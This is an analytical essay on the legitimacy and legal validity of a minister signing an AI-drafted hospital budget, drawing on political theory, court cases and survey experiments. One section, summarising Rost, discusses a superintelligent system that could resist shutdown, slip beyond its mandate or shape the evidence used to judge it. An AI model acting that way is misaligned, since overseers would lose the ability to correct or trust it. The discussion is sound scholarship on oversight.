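The paper calls its analysis preliminary, and the comparison is weakest on the duty to give reasons. An agency must give the true reasons for its decision and may not make up plausible ones afterwards. The faithfulness tests show that a language model's written reasoning often fails this standard. Caputo hopes that better tools for looking inside models will eventually reveal more about why models act as they do than anyone can learn about officials. That may happen, but a ministry signing an order this year can't rely on it.

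### A system far more capable than its voters

Congress can oversee an agency that knows more than Congress does because the gap in knowledge is limited. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) considers what happens when the gap is enormous. Rost imagines a superintelligent system with one narrow task, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty, and most of the safeguards a cautious voter would ask for. It has constitutional limits and regular votes on whether to renew it, and human institutions can overrule or dissolve it. Rost also assumes that the system tries to do its job.

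Rost tests this arrangement against six requirements and finds that it fails four of them for structural reasons. Better design might fix two of these failures: the tendency of the system's powers to grow and the danger of depending on a single system. Rost thinks the other two require new political theory. Citizens can't assess justifications that no human can follow, and they remain under the power of an agent they can't effectively challenge, however kindly it treats them.

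The five conditions do not all fare equally badly in such a case.

Writing down a system's scope is easier than keeping the system within it. Rost expects legislatures to be impressed by the system's work and vote it more tasks. In an emergency it might exceed its powers, and people would approve afterwards because the action worked. Boundaries are also blurred, since hospital budgets affect ambulances and roads. Each extension may be democratic, which makes the overall drift hard to object to. But a court doesn't have to understand the system to enforce a rule that bars it from setting transport budgets, so the scope condition could still be met if the limits are simple and someone independent enforces them.

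A limited term is the easiest condition to keep, because anyone can tell when it has ended. Rost's historical comparison is the Roman dictator, whom the Senate appointed in an emergency for no more than six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, ended the crisis in sixteen days and resigned. But Cincinnatus was not vastly cleverer than the senators, who could see that the crisis was over. A fixed term guarantees voters a say in whether to renew a superintelligent system, but they might have little to go on except information that the system had helped to produce.

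The system's aims remain only partly intelligible to voters. They can still insist that no town be more than an hour from a maternity ward and check that the system complies, but it is much harder for them to tell whether its target captures everything they care about. Rost describes a regress in which people need a good measure of success to judge the system by its results, but may be unable to tell whether the measure is good without abilities that the system has and they lack. Choosing between people and years of life was manageable because there were two numbers to compare. A far more capable system could face trade-offs that no voter has thought of.

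The ability to notice failure is weakened more. Rost draws a comparison with central banks, which publish their minutes, answer questions in parliament, and can have their leaders replaced. If a bank is secretive, legislators can still question the governor and check for themselves whether inflation is on target. Rost argues that when a system far exceeds its overseers in every relevant respect, these checks stop being independent and fail together, because they all depend on the overseers' ability to judge its performance. Such a system might also influence the figures people use to judge it, or change the world so much that nobody could tell what would have happened without it.

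This seems overstated for some failures. Hospital deaths can be counted no matter how clever the system is. A ministry could also let its own staff set the budgets in a few regions, so that citizens could compare the results with the system's. This would lead to more deaths if the system is better, and it would detect only fairly large failures, but it would keep some evidence out of the system's control.

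The real ability to withdraw is the condition most at risk, because it requires a system that accepts shutdown even though it could prevent it. Rost sees three ways to get such a system, and each has a problem. The system might value being correctable, but giving it that value is the unsolved problem of alignment. Engineers might make resistance impossible, but nobody has shown how to do that at this level of capability. Or the system might be too weak to resist, but then it would not be the system Rost imagined. Rost leaves open that a system might also accept correction because it recognizes that human trust helps it govern well.

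Even a perfectly obedient system could become impossible to leave. After twenty years, perhaps no one at the ministry would remember how to draw up a hospital budget, and voters would have to choose between the system and chaos. Their approval would then be weak evidence that they endorsed the system. The regions that still set their own budgets would reduce this risk too, because their staff would keep the skills.

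Rost considers the objection that the test is rigged because its requirements come from theories that assume citizens can follow their government's reasoning. Rost replies that the test doesn't fail everything, since existing institutions get mixed results on it. This shows that the test can distinguish between human institutions, but not that it is fair to a superhuman one. Someone who cares only about a government's results would still have to answer the regress, because she needs a way to know what those results are.

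The hospital system is much less capable than Rost's, and it could meet all five conditions. Parliament could authorize it for four years to set only hospital budgets, under published trade-offs, with outside auditors and a tested way of returning to the old formula. A minister who then signed an order because the system had produced it would have a much better claim to be acting within her commission than one who decided on her own to trust the system's record.

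### Lafont's objection to blind deference

The philosopher Cristina Lafont would still have doubts. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she criticizes proposals that try to get around citizens' disagreement, ignorance or poor debate by handing decisions to someone else. She takes self-government to mean that nobody has to obey laws they can't accept as at least reasonable after reflection. She accepts that some deference is unavoidable in a large society, but she opposes blind deference, where people have to accept whatever others decide and get no chance to examine or contest it. Her objection applies whether the decisions are made by experts, a group of citizens chosen by lot, or even the majority.

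In *Sticking to the Long Road of Participatory Democracy*, a reply to her critics, she contrasts her view with one that values public debate only because it identifies better policies faster. If debate had no other value, a system that identified better policies even faster would make it unnecessary.

The objection also applies to algorithms. Deferring blindly to an algorithm is a lot like deferring blindly to experts, except that citizens can ask an expert for her reasons. A referendum doesn't remove the problem, because if 51% vote for Landru, the other 49% have to defer to the majority, and then everyone has to defer to Landru.

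Slater also takes up Lafont's worry that people with no direct part in decisions may stop following politics. If so, a standing authorization could gradually undermine itself, because voters would know least about public policy when the time came to renew the authorization.

A defender of standing authorization can answer that deference comes in degrees. A citizen who can read an independent audit, appeal against a closure and vote to replace the system is not deferring blindly. This answer is fair for most budgets but less convincing for the town that loses its ward, even if the town voted for the system and still thinks it a sensible way to set budgets. On Christiano's view, good evidence that the system is pursuing the agreed aims might be enough. On Lafont's view, the townspeople must be able to consider whether the closure itself is reasonable, so someone has to give them a reason for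 it, and if the system can't, the minister has to find one before she signs.

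## What courts require a signing official to know

A minister who can't give a town a reason for closing its ward may have to explain herself to a judge. The town can ask a court to set the order aside, and the judge will ask whether it is legally valid, meaning that she made it as the law requires and it therefore has legal force. Validity is a narrower question than legitimacy, but courts have had to say fairly exactly when a signature counts as a decision.

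### The pen and the decision

The US Constitution provides that a president who approves a bill shall sign it. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Whether the President May Sign a Bill* (2005) that he needn't hold the pen himself. He can tell a subordinate to put his signature on the bill, for instance with an autopen, a machine that reproduces it. This is useful if he is travelling when a bill has to take effect at once to prevent a government shutdown. The office relied on an old rule of English law. In 1701 Chief Justice Holt held that a man could authorize someone else to write his name on a bill of exchange, and that the law would treat it as his own act. But the office emphasized that the president may delegate only the physical signing and must still make the decision to approve the bill himself.

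The opinion is advice to the president and doesn't bind the courts. The Volokh Conspiracy's *What Does “Sign” Mean?* discussed it when President Obama planned to have a bill signed this way while he was abroad. Blackman's *In sum, the President’s use of the auto-pen* (2011) pointed to an article that concluded the opposite, that nobody may sign a bill for the president outside his presence.

The same distinction is central to the dispute over President Biden's autopen. In June 2025 President Trump ordered an investigation into whether Biden's aides had used it to make decisions that were Biden's to make. Biden said he had made the decisions himself, and in July he told the *New York Times* that he had approved every pardon orally, although for large groups of prisoners he had approved the criteria and not each name. In October the Republican majority on the House Oversight Committee said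 it considered autopen actions void if no proper record showed Biden's approval. In late November and early December, Trump announced that he was cancelling documents signed with the autopen. By the end of 2025 no court had held any of them void. Trump can't repeal a statute by announcement, and a court would probably have to rule on a pardon only if the government tried to prosecute or imprison its recipient.

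The use of an autopen matters very little, especially for pardons, since the Constitution doesn't say that a president has to sign them. The serious question is whether Biden made the decisions. It seems fair to call the result his decision if the criteria were definite and his staff only looked up who met them, but if the staff had to judge who deserved mercy, they made part of the decision. Similarly, when a minister sets limits and lets a formula produce the budgets, how much she has decided depends on how much the limits leave open.

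### When officials decide for the minister

In Britain a minister can often leave even the decision to a civil servant. In *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943), a civil servant had used a minister's power to requisition a company's factory during the war. *The grounds of challenge*, a textbook chapter, explains that the Court of Appeal rejected the company's complaint because the law gives ministers far too many functions to exercise in person. Civil servants normally exercise them under the minister's authority.

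Lord Greene, who gave the leading judgment, also left judges little to review. In a passage quoted in *Ministers May Act through Civil Servants*, he said a court could check whether the decision fell within the power Parliament had given and whether the government had acted in good faith, but not whether the decision was reasonable. British courts have since gone further, beginning a few years later when Lord Greene himself set out the classic test for decisions so unreasonable that a court may strike them down.

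Under *Carltona*, officials can make decisions on a minister's behalf, so she apparently doesn't have to understand the hospital order herself. But in *Carltona* itself, a responsible official made the decision about the factory and presumably knew why. The rule lets a minister share the work of understanding among the people in her ministry, and it assumes that she answers to Parliament for what they do. The court had no reason to consider whether she may sign something that none of them understands.

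A minister is also not treated as knowing everything her officials know. The Court of Appeal considered this issue in 2005, after the British government had banned kava-kava, a herbal remedy for anxiety. One minister had approved a ban on selling it as a medicine, and another had approved a ban on using it in food. Professor Ernst, a leading authority, opposed the prohibition based on his meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones. Health food sellers complained that the ministers had not known this when they decided. The lower court held that the law could treat ministers as knowing whatever the responsible civil servants knew.

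According to Casemine's summary of *National Association of Health Stores & Anor*, the Court of Appeal rejected that view. Ministers don't need to know every detail, but they must know or be told enough to take everything legally relevant into account. The sellers still lost, because the minister who banned the medicine knew that Ernst dissented and had seen a summary of his objections.

So officials can act with the minister's authority, but she doesn't know what they know unless somebody briefs her. With the track-record order, nobody tells her anything about this year's budgets, so she would probably fail the test if the statute requires her to consider journey times. The table in the effects-only order might be enough to pass it, especially with a note of the towns' objections. The system's inscrutability would still make it difficult to brief her on how those objections were answered.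 A civil servant who has answered a scientist's objection can explain that answer to the minister, but the people who run the system may be able to say only that the objection was somewhere in the data.

### Approving the proposals of a private body

The company that built the hospital system is outside the ministry. The US Supreme Court considered another outside body in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission, or FCC, makes phone companies pay into a fund that subsidizes services for poor and rural customers, schools and libraries. A private non-profit company forecasts how much the fund will need each quarter, and the FCC uses the forecast to set the charge. Under the FCC's own rules, the figures count as approved if it does nothing for fourteen days after they come out.

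A lower court had found the arrangement unconstitutional, partly because it suspected the FCC of rubber-stamping the company's figures. The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. It held that the company only advised the FCC, because the company had to follow the FCC's rules and the FCC could change the company's figures. The FCC therefore kept the power to decide, even though it seldom had to use that power visibly.

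The ruling is very permissive, and a ministry could argue that its own supplier likewise only makes proposals. But the company's task was to forecast costs under detailed rules, and FCC staff could redo the calculations if a figure looked wrong. If nobody at the ministry can tell a bad budget from a good one, its formal power to revise the system's draft is hard to use. We can't tell from this case how a court would rule on that situation.

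### The secretary who had not heard the evidence

American judges were much stricter in a dispute about livestock that reached the Supreme Court four times. A statute let the Secretary of Agriculture set the fees that agents at the Kansas City stockyards could charge, but only after a "full hearing". In the first case, *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the agents alleged that the Secretary had signed an order without hearing or reading any of the evidence. An acting secretary had listened to the oral arguments. The Secretary had learned about the case only by talking to his staff, although he claimed in the order to have given "careful consideration of the entire record".

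The Court held that the order would be void if the allegations were true, and sent the case back for the lower court to examine them. The Secretary's own statement that he had considered the record couldn't settle the matter, since officials could then escape any legal condition by claiming to have met it. Assistants could take, sift and analyse the evidence, but because "the one who decides must hear", the Secretary had to weigh it himself.

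The Court was particularly troubled by how the two men had divided the work. If the official who heard the arguments had also made the order, the only question would have been whether the Secretary could delegate the task. Instead, the Secretary took responsibility for the order without having heard the arguments, and the official who had heard them took no responsibility for it. The track-record order divides the work in the same way, except that the system that weighed the evidence couldn't take responsibility even if the ministry wanted it to.

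This rule is narrow. The Court described fee-setting under this statute as resembling a judge's work and contrasted it with ordinary executive action, where officials may act on all sorts of considerations. Setting a national hospital budget looks more like ordinary executive action. The rule would help the town only if parliament had required the minister to hold a hearing and base the decision on the evidence.

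The requirement is also hard to enforce. In *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the U.S. Supreme Court declared the order void for lack of a full hearing. The Secretary then reopened the proceedings and arrived at the same rates for the disputed period, with more than half a million dollars at stake. This time the trial court let the agents question him at length about what he had discussed with his subordinates and how he had studied the record, which had 1,340 printed pages and thousands of pages of exhibits.

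In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the new order and said the Secretary of Agriculture should never have had to answer questions about how he reached it. Nobody may question a judge about how he reached a verdict, and the Court thought officials doing similar work deserved the same respect. Justice Roberts, dissenting, didn't believe the Secretary had really taken account of changed conditions. He noted that the new findings on costs matched the old ones to the fourth decimal place, with one immaterial exception.

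American law thus required the Secretary to consider the evidence but largely protected him from questions about whether he had. Someone trying to prove that an official signed without considering the evidence has to rely on circumstances such as when the file arrived and when she signed it.

### Seven hundred pages in an evening

Australian judges had unusually good evidence of that kind in a case about two men facing deportation. On 14 December 2016 a court set aside the immigration minister's decisions to cancel the visas of Mr Taulahi, who had come from Tonga at twelve, and Mr Carrascalao, who had come from East Timor at seven. It ordered the government to release them immediately. About four hours later, with both men still in detention, the minister cancelled their visas again. He signed the first decision at 8.18 pm and the second at 8.25 pm.

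The files ran to about 330 and 370 pages. Migration Alliance (2017) recounts that the complete files reached the minister's office less than an hour before he made the decisions, so he could have spent at most about five seconds on each page if he read everything. In both cases he adopted the department's draft reasons unaltered and signed a statement that he had considered all the information before him. Taulahi's lawyers had emailed their arguments two hours earlier, but the minister never saw them because nobody was checking those addresses for such cases.

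In *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017), the Federal Court of Australia set aside both of the minister's decisions because he hadn't had time to consider them properly. The minister had accepted that he had to give the merits of each case genuine consideration, which the court took to require an "active intellectual process". The court said that such a finding should not be made lightly and that the visa holders had to prove it. But the minister had given no evidence about what he had read or how much he remembered from the earlier decisions.

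The judges were especially careful because the statute let only the minister in person use this power and gave the people affected no right to a hearing first. Parliament had removed most of their other protections, so the minister's own attention to the case mattered more.

The minister didn't have to read every page, since his staff could prepare summaries. The judges set three limits. A summary with serious gaps may suggest that the minister didn't consider the case properly. A summary of an argument may lose the force of the original, though this is less of a danger with facts. And if the department has told the minister to consider the documents personally, he can't just use the summary instead. The second limit is relevant to any ministry that asks a language model to condense eighty hospitals' objections into two pages.

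Donnelly (2018) finds the judgment paradoxical. He agrees that the minister had not engaged actively with the cases as a whole, but complains that the judges also went to some lengths to show that the minister had engaged actively in justifying his decisions. Well-argued reasons normally suggest that somebody has thought hard, but when a department drafts them, they are evidence only of the department's thinking.

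The Federal Court of Australia's later case *Chetcuti v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2019) concerned how long a minister had spent on a file before signing. The government wanted to deport Mr Chetcuti, who had lived in Australia since he was two, after he had served a sentence for murder. The file of about 130 pages had been on the minister's desk since 9.16 in the morning. At 10.14 his office learned that a judge had set aside his earlier decision, and at 10.25 he signed a new one. Chetcuti argued that the minister had started reading only after the news came, which would have given him eleven minutes, or again about five seconds a page. The minister's lawyers argued that he could have had up to 69 minutes. The first judge found no proof that he had started late, but the appeal court quashed the decision. The minister then spent about an hour on another decision, and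 in 2020 the Federal Court dismissed a challenge to it.

The law seems to allow a minister to adopt someone else's draft unchanged, provided that he has had a real chance to disagree with it. In another case about a minister who had adopted draft reasons without alteration, the Federal Court of Australia dismissed the appeal.

A minister could meet this standard even if she can't understand the reasoning behind an order. If she spends a week on the table of effects, reads the objections and asks for changes, she has engaged in an active intellectual process. The Australian judges asked whether the minister had considered the merits, and didn't require him to know how his department had arrived at each sentence of the draft.

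But they quoted a stricter passage from an earlier case about protecting an Aboriginal site. Justice Burchett said there that where a statute requires a minister to consider people's representations, the minister has to understand the facts and arguments in them, and can't simply rely on other people's assessment of their worth. Suppose the hospital statute required the minister to consider what the towns told her, and the AI system had read their letters and scored each objection. She would break this rule if she adopted the scores without knowing what the letters said. She could have help finding out what the towns argued, but she would have to judge the arguments herself.

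### A letter that nobody had decided to send

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), another case in the Federal Court of Australia, the question was whether a tax official had made a decision at all. The official used a computer template to produce a letter telling Mr Pintarich that a lump sum would settle his tax debt, including interest, if he paid by a certain date. He paid, but the tax office then said the letter had been a mistake and he still owed interest.

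Two of the three judges sided with the tax office. They held that a decision normally requires someone to reach a conclusion by a mental process and then express it. The letter expressed a conclusion that nobody had reached. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision must adapt to automation. He also thought it would be wrong to let officials disown what looks like a decision by citing what they had been thinking.

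The citizen lost under the majority's rule, even though the rule seems to defend human judgment. If it applied to hospital budgets, a minister who regretted a generous budget might claim that she had never really decided on it. Her signature would make this harder to believe, because she at least decided to sign. Parliaments can also change the rule. Australia's Migration Act lets the minister arrange for computer programs to make certain decisions and treats those decisions as the minister's own.

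### Rules that citizens have to be able to follow

These cases all concern an official's state of mind. Italian and German judges have instead asked whether the people affected can understand what the state is doing.

In Italy, an algorithm assigned teachers to schools across the country. Some complained that it had sent them far away, against their preferences, while lower-ranked teachers got better posts. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, ruled in April 2019 that the algorithm had to be "knowable". The ministry had to disclose who had made it, how it worked, what priorities it applied and what data it used. It also had to translate the technical formula into the corresponding legal rule, in terms that citizens and judges could understand. In December 2019 the Council added that the supplier's interest in secrecy did not justify withholding this information, that a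 person had to be able to check the result and confirm or reject it, and that the algorithm must not discriminate. It accepted that authorities could use algorithms under these conditions, even for decisions that involve discretion.

These rulings would be the hardest for the hospital minister to satisfy. If nobody can state the rule by which the system divided the money, nobody can explain it to the towns. Her own reasons for signing might satisfy the demand for human control, but they wouldn't make the algorithm knowable. She could argue that the Council was concerned with secrecy, since the teachers' algorithm applied rules that people had written and could therefore disclose and explain. Italian judges might not apply the same requirement to a system that nobody can explain, but it would be odd if a ministry could avoid the requirement by buying a system that is even harder to understand.

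The German Federal Constitutional Court set a similar standard for elections in March 2009. About two million people had used voting computers in the 2005 federal election. The Court held that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting reliably, without special technical knowledge. Official tests of sample machines couldn't replace such checks, because voters would have to trust the experts. One faulty program could also affect many votes at once.

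But the Court accepted that voting machines could be constitutional even if voters didn't understand the software, as long as citizens had another way to check the result, such as a paper record of each vote. A voter who can watch people count the papers doesn't need to know how the machine works. The hospital order has no equivalent of the paper record, because there is no correct distribution of the money to compare the order with.

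In November 2023 the same court divided over whether voters must understand the electoral law itself. A 2020 reform had changed how votes turn into seats, to limit the growth of parliament. Members of three opposition parties argued that its provisions were incomprehensible. Five judges upheld them. In their view, the provisions on allocating seats mainly address the officials who apply them, so it was enough that those officials could work out what they meant, even if voters could not calculate the distribution of seats from the text.

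Three judges dissented. They held that the state derives its democratic legitimacy from voting, so voters must be able to tell from the law how their votes may affect the result. The majority accepted that a voter can authorize a parliament through a procedure that only specialists fully grasp, but the dissenters held that such a procedure weakens the authorization itself.

The disagreement resembles the one between Christiano, who lets citizens rely on experts for the means, and Lafont, who objects when they have to do so blindly. The majority's position is easier to accept, because many electoral systems use formulas that few voters could explain. The provisions were complicated, but specialists could explain to any voter what had happened to her vote and could point out an error in the count. So even the majority's view gives little support to a formula that no official could interpret.

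### The pattern

Courts require a signing official to know more when the statute names her personally, when it requires a hearing, or when her decision could seriously harm someone. The Australian minister, for example, held a personal power to decide whether two men could stay with their families. When the work is routine administration, or when the law allows others to do it, courts usually ask only whether the right institution stayed in control.

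What she has to know also depends on the law she is applying. In the kava-kava and Carrascalao cases, the judges looked at whether the minister had learned the relevant facts and objections and had a chance to consider them. Neither case required a minister to know how each recommendation was produced. The process did matter in the Italian rulings, because the algorithm was the rule that the state applied to the teachers. It also mattered in the voting-machine judgment, because the people must be able to check the elections that transfer their authority.

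On these standards, the effects-only order would probably survive in many courts, though perhaps not in Italy, if the minister studied the table and the objections. The track-record order is more likely to fail, unless the statute lets her approve the system as a whole. A court might uphold the blind order if parliament had authorized budgets by formula, or if the order's limits were tight enough to count as the decision. The blind order would probably fail if the statute required her to weigh each closure, since she couldn't know in advance which wards would close.

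These cases all dealt with people, written rules, or machines whose makers could explain them. No judge had to rule on a case where a minister signed an order knowing its effects and having good reasons of her own, but nobody could explain how a machine had drafted it. These predictions are therefore extrapolations.

### Why a valid order may still lack legitimacy

Parliament could solve the legal problem with a one-line statute under which the system's budgets count as the minister's decision. A court would then have no reason to ask what she had read. The order would be valid, but the town would know no more about why it had lost its ward, and the arguments about whether citizens can authorize what nobody understands would remain. In some countries the constitution might prevent such a statute, but one can also ask whether a constitution requires enough.

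Judges also limit their scrutiny of officials for reasons unrelated to whether those officials deserve to be obeyed. They protected the Secretary of Agriculture from questions out of respect for the independence of his office, and Australian judges make the visa holder prove that the minister didn't think about the case. These rules may be sensible, since courts don't want to run the government and can't know what an official was thinking, but they let an official who signed without looking win because nobody can prove it. Her order then stands, but the judgment isn't evidence that she had a moral right to make it.

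Private law can likewise bind a café owner to small print she hasn't read, or a lender to acts it ratified without knowing the facts. A decision can also keep its legal force despite a legal defect. The German judges found the use of the voting computers unconstitutional but did not annul the election, since they saw no sign of errors or manipulation that would have changed the result. In the kava-kava case, the Court of Appeal left the bans standing even though the consultation was flawed and the food regulations lacked an exemption they should have had. Since a legal defect doesn't always deprive a decision of legal force, it would be surprising if every defect destroyed its legitimacy.

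Validity still matters because an order that breaks the legal conditions on the minister's power is normally outside what citizens authorized, so the town's lawyers would be right to look for such a breach. If they don't find one, the judge will uphold the closure, and the mayor will know that the minister did what parliament required of her. He can still argue that parliament should have required her to find out why his town lost its ward while the next valley kept its own.

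## What people accept as legitimate, and how much review a signature contains

The mayor may think parliament asked too little of the minister, but other citizens might be content with her signature. Researchers can test this by describing the same decision to different people, varying who made it, and comparing the answers. Such experiments measure perceived legitimacy, people's belief that a decision ought to be accepted. Finding out how much checking a signature involves requires different evidence.

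### Politicians, an AI system, or both

The experiment closest to the hospital order also concerns a budget. Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, gave 572 members of a German online panel a short text about how the European Union might divide its annual budget. Everyone saw the same chart of spending. One group read that politicians had decided alone, another that an AI system had decided alone, and a third that politicians had passed what an AI system suggested. Participants then rated the decision on five-point scales.

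People liked the system least when it decided alone. It scored about half a point lower than politicians alone on whether citizens could take part in the decision and influence it, and about a third of a point lower on whether the process was fair and appropriate. People were also less willing to accept the result, although the budget was identical. Their reluctance surprised the researchers, who had expected AI to do well on results.

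When politicians passed the AI system's proposals, ratings for fairness and acceptance were about the same as when politicians decided alone. But people rated citizens' say in the decision about a quarter of a point lower than under politicians alone, who had themselves scored only 1.9 out of 5.

The politicians' approval therefore seems to have had much of the effect a defender of the minister's signature would hope for. But the text didn't say whether the politicians understood the proposals, so some participants may have imagined a minister signing the open order and others a minister signing the blind order. The panel also consisted of volunteers, most of them university-educated. Two of the groups had fewer than 200 people, so the study could have missed a small difference.

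*With AI through the energy crisis?* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026) found a similar pattern in a survey of 1,205 Germans in the summer of 2022. In its scenario, a regional authority approved sites for wind turbines, which an AI system had proposed in one version and a citizens' council had chosen in the other. Respondents rated the AI version about 0.23 points lower on how much say citizens had, but the study detected no difference in fairness, expected results or acceptance. Even the lower rating may have little to do with AI, since a citizens' council is a very visible way of taking part and most planning decisions don't have one.

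Participants' opinions of wind power predicted their answers much better than the source of the proposals did. People who liked wind turbines were more willing to accept the decision and also thought the process was fairer. Similarly, a town that lost its ward may judge the minister's procedure more harshly than a town that gained money from the same order.

### Trust and the feeling of control

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, look more closely at what people dislike. They start from principal-agent theory, which covers cases where a principal gives a task to an agent who knows more than she does and whom she can't fully watch. Agents in this theory usually have interests of their own. An AI system may have none, but its outputs can still differ from what the government wants because of biased data or a badly chosen objective.

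The researchers expected three problems when governments delegate decisions to AI. The principal may be unable to assess how the agent decides. She may become too dependent on the agent to take the task back. And people may have no effective way to contest the agent's decisions. In a democracy the public is the ultimate principal, so they expected citizens who noticed these problems to feel that they were losing control. The researchers call the danger "failure by success", because early gains in efficiency encourage governments to use AI more widely before the problems become apparent.

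The study recruited 1,201 people in the United Kingdom and analysed the answers of 1,198. Each person read about tax administration, welfare benefits and bail decisions in random order, seeing one of five versions of each.

In the basic tax version, officials check returns by hand, which is slow and leads to mistakes. In the favourable AI version, a system checks each return in seconds, refunds arrive sooner and costs fall. The other three versions each add a problem to the favourable one. In the dependency version, the tax office has laid off so many auditors that it can no longer do without the system. In the contestability version, a human auditor must officially sign every assessment, but there are so many that the auditors adopt most without review. In the assessability version, the system's maker refuses to disclose its criteria, the tax office isn't sure what they are, and critics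 suspect that the system favours the rich.

After each text, participants rated their trust in government and their sense of losing control on scales from 1 to 7. The average scores for the tax texts were as follows.

| Version | Trust in government | Sense of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Officials only | 3.31 | 3.98 |
| AI with benefits | 3.72 | 4.33 |
| AI, and the office depends on it | 2.76 | 5.48 |
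| AI, and the human signature is a formality | 2.74 | 5.42 |
| AI, and nobody can assess its criteria | 2.66 | 5.48 |

Across all three subjects, the favourable version raised trust by about half a point but also increased the sense of losing control by 0.36 points. Each of the problems lowered trust by about half a point compared with officials only and increased the sense of losing control by 1.2 to 1.3 points. After reading about one of the problems, roughly two-thirds of participants wanted the state to use less AI.

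Of these experiments, the one with signed tax assessments comes closest to testing an official who approves what she hasn't considered. The signature did little to reassure people once they knew that nobody had checked the assessment. In a similar version of the welfare texts, a supervisor approves benefit decisions without meaningful review. People's sense of losing control rose by 1.14 points, but their trust fell by only 0.2, which could have been due to chance.

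The texts change several things at once, so the results are hard to apply to the minister. In the contestability version, the system also handles the first appeal against its own assessments, and a citizen must go to court before a human looks at the case. The assessability version combines a trade secret, real inscrutability and suspected bias towards the rich, and people may have reacted mostly to the bias. No version describes an official who can't follow the system but studies its results, finds her own reasons and sometimes refuses to sign.

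Some of the questions also resemble the texts. In the contestability version, "an anonymous machine" makes the important tax decisions, and one statement about control mentions "anonymous forces", so agreeing with it may partly reflect having read the text. Similarly, one of the two statements about trust is about whether the government makes "quick and good decisions", and people who got the favourable version had just read praise of the system's speed. The direction of the results is believable, but the figures probably exaggerate how strongly people would react to a real tax office.

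### Which kind of human involvement people want

Other studies vary the safeguards around a system. *What Do People Want From Algorithms?* (2025) found that people considered government algorithms more acceptable if those affected received notice, an explanation and a chance to be heard, and if a human took part in the decision. The policy area mattered most to whether people thought a system was acceptable and fair, while accuracy mattered most to whether they thought it was efficient. Martin and Waldman, in *Governing Algorithmic Decisions*, also found that human involvement raised perceived legitimacy, and that people judged automated decisions differently when more was at stake.

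But merely adding human oversight may not make a system seem fairer, according to the review *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025). Who the person is may be part of the reason. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) found that the human decision-maker's profile affected how able and honest people thought she was, which in turn affected how fair they found the decision.

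People might think a hospital statistician better able than the minister to review the order, but nobody elected the statistician. An experiment could vary who signs and what the signer knows, to measure how much of the public's approval depends on the signer's office and how much on her understanding. For example, an elected minister could sign the track-record order in one version, and an unelected expert could sign the open order in another. None of these studies makes that comparison.

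### Legitimacy as what audiences believe

Some scholars equate legitimacy with public belief. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) defines it as a widespread belief, among people subject to power, that those who hold power exercise it rightfully. This is perceived legitimacy, but Abiri states his definition openly and so avoids the confusion that Stone and Mittelstadt criticise. Like them, he denies that good performance is enough for legitimacy. Social media made it far easier to speak and organise, but people still asked why a few companies should set the rules for public speech. Similarly, the public could refuse to recognise the authority of a perfectly benevolent AI system.

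Abiri thinks governments can make recognition more likely by making the rules for AI in institutions that people already regard as entitled to make rules. They should also explain those rules in forms the public knows how to read, and let people challenge a decision before an impartial reviewer who can change it. He calls opacity a "legitimacy defect" because even an accurate decision looks arbitrary to people who can't tell why it was made. Where no one can explain each decision, he would accept substitutes, such as published principles for the whole system, short letters giving reasons in high-stakes cases, and a reliable way to appeal.

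These are sensible recommendations, and many of them would also satisfy people who think of legitimacy as a moral property. But people can accept an authority as legitimate even if it has no moral right to rule, as one of Abiri's own examples shows. He cites research by Fu, Xu and Zhang, who found that giving a policy a proper legal form made it seem more legitimate to people in China, even when the policy was online censorship and the law protected no rights. The legal form gave them no more say over the censors. Abiri himself warns against procedures that impress the public without constraining anyone.

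In the experiment on tax offices, the favourable description of AI raised trust when it didn't mention whether anyone could follow the system, but trust fell when the text stated that nobody could. A ministry that wanted public approval might therefore do best to keep quiet about the opacity of its hospital system. This secrecy would make the order more legitimate for as long as it lasted if legitimacy is belief, but it is a further reason to doubt the order if legitimacy is a moral property. Abiri could answer that such approval won't survive a scandal. That is probably true, but it doesn't explain why the silence was wrong, only why the ministry might regret it.

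Survey data can still bear on the moral question. If the minister's right to sign depends on what citizens authorized her to do, then it matters whether they expected her to weigh each closure herself. A survey can be evidence of how people understood her power when they gave it, though it can't grant or withdraw that power. Researchers would have to ask what people think a minister's job includes, which is much more useful here than asking whether they trust the government.

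The data are also useful to anyone who thinks, as Lafont does, that citizens must be able to accept a decision after reflection, although the participants didn't reflect much before answering. Half of those in the British study finished the whole survey in six and a half minutes or less. They might have worried less about inscrutable systems, or much more, after a day of hearing from towns, doctors and engineers. Even then, their agreement wouldn't show that they were right.

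### What a signature filters out

Participants reacted badly when they read that a signature was a formality. Whether a real signature is one depends partly on what the signer stops. Suppose an AI system makes many proposals, and a share *q* of them is bad. The signer rejects bad proposals at rate *d* and, by mistake, good ones at rate *f*. The share of bad decisions among those she signs is then

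*q*(1 − *d*) / [*q*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *q*)(1 − *f*)]

The numerator is the share of all proposals that are bad and get signed, and the denominator is the share of all proposals that get signed. If *d* equals *f*, the result is still *q*, so a signer who rejects proposals at random doesn't improve the decisions, even if she rejects many. Her review multiplies the odds that a decision is bad by (1 − *d*)/(1 − *f*), which lowers them only if she is more likely to reject a bad proposal than a good one.

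The table shows four signers who each receive 1,000 proposals, of which 20 are bad.

| Signer | Bad ones rejected | Good ones rejected | Share of all proposals rejected | Bad share of what she signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 2.0% |
| Rejects at random | 1 | 49 | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| Catches half the bad ones, with some false alarms | 10 | 49 | 5.9% | 1.1% |
| Catches half the bad ones, with no false alarms | 10 | 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

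The signer who rejects half the bad proposals (*d* = 50%) and 5% of the good ones (*f* = 5%) nearly halves the share of bad decisions. But five out of six of her rejections are mistakes, because there are so many more good proposals than bad ones.

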